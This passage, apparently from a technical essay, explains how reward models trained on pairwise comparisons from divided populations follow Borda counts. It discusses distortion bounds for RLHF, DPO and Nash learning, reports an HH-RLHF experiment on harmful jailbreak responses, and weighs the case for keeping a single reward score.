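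Collecting more comparisons of A and B hardly helps. If the minority preferred B by 8 points instead of 10, A would be better by 0.1 points on average. But the share choosing A would change by only 0.003 percentage points, and detecting that would take hundreds of millions of answers.

### Why the reward follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats a rater's identity as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms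 the few who need the money.

Their main theorem is that if a reward model can give each response any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others. This follows from the earlier result about average win rates, because a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate.

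If raters always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is also its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater who finds a response disastrous and one who finds it slightly worse than the rest both rank it last, so their judgments count equally against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this could also be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

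The Borda ranking agrees with average utility if hidden context acts like noise with the same distribution for every response. Otherwise it may not, and no other algorithm can guarantee the right order from anonymous comparisons alone, because populations that differ on which response is better on average can still produce identical choices. Borda counts can also give raters a reason to answer dishonestly, since voting against a favourite's closest rival may help the favourite.

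The researchers tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model and training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
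|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Cautious score from a distribution, both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model learned a distribution of possible scores for each response, and the researchers used a value near the bottom of it as the score. A response that looks excellent by one standard and terrible by the other therefore gets a low score. This reduced the number of harmful choices without information about which standard each rater had used. However, scoring every response by its worst plausible value is a policy decision that the data cannot justify.

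### How far average utility can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly an alignment method can serve a divided population. They assume that each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies differences in utility by β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 5 means that the method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility.

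For example, suppose β = 10, and 1% of users value B at 1 and A at 0, while the other 99% value A at 0.0021 and B at 0. The large group is almost indifferent, so it chooses A 50.5% of the time, and the small group almost never chooses A. A still wins 50.02% of all comparisons, so a method that follows the majority will produce A, even though B's average utility is 0.01, nearly five times A's average of about 0.0021.

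Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

The limit is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.00 for β = 10. Nash learning comes close to it however the developer samples the pairs, and even when the policy must stay near a reference policy.

RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, its distortion is at least about β and at most proportional to β². With a limit, the sizes of the fitted rewards matter as well as their order, and the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

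These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. If we divide the values in the 90-to-10 example by 10 and set β to 10, people's choices stay the same, but producing A instead of B loses only about a tenth of the available average utility. The analysis also assumes that one user's utility can be added to another's, which we cannot confirm from any set of choices.

### The case for keeping one score

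Direct evidence against a single score is weak. Ye and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry model predicts only about 70% of preference labels correctly in practice, and argue that people's preferences may be too complicated for it. But noise alone could explain that figure. When two clips have returns of 2 and 1, even a perfect Bradley-Terry model predicts only 73% of individual choices correctly.

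A better test would check whether log-odds add up along chains of real choices. Dawkins's 1969 comparisons can't settle this, because the Gaussian and Laplace curves also fit them very well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a related test on AI agents that had learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They offered each agent every pair from 24 objects and fitted a score to each object using three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This tests whether the scores put the objects in the right order more than whether log-odds add up, and trained agents may choose quite differently from people.

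A single score also has practical advantages. It always identifies a best response, even among thousands of candidates, and ordinary reinforcement learning can use it directly. Developers can easily look for flaws in the reward model, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, by sorting responses by reward and reading the highest-scoring ones. A cyclic preference model may have no top-ranked responses to read.

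For a divided population, a developer could still use scores by fitting a separate one for each group of raters. Each of the four groups in the cycle example has a simple ranking, so no group's preferences form a cycle. The developer would need to record who gave each answer and decide openly how to weigh the groups against one another. Separate scores still would not fully solve the problem of the strong minority. Those raters would choose A only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so their answers would show clearly that they prefer B but give very little information about how strongly.
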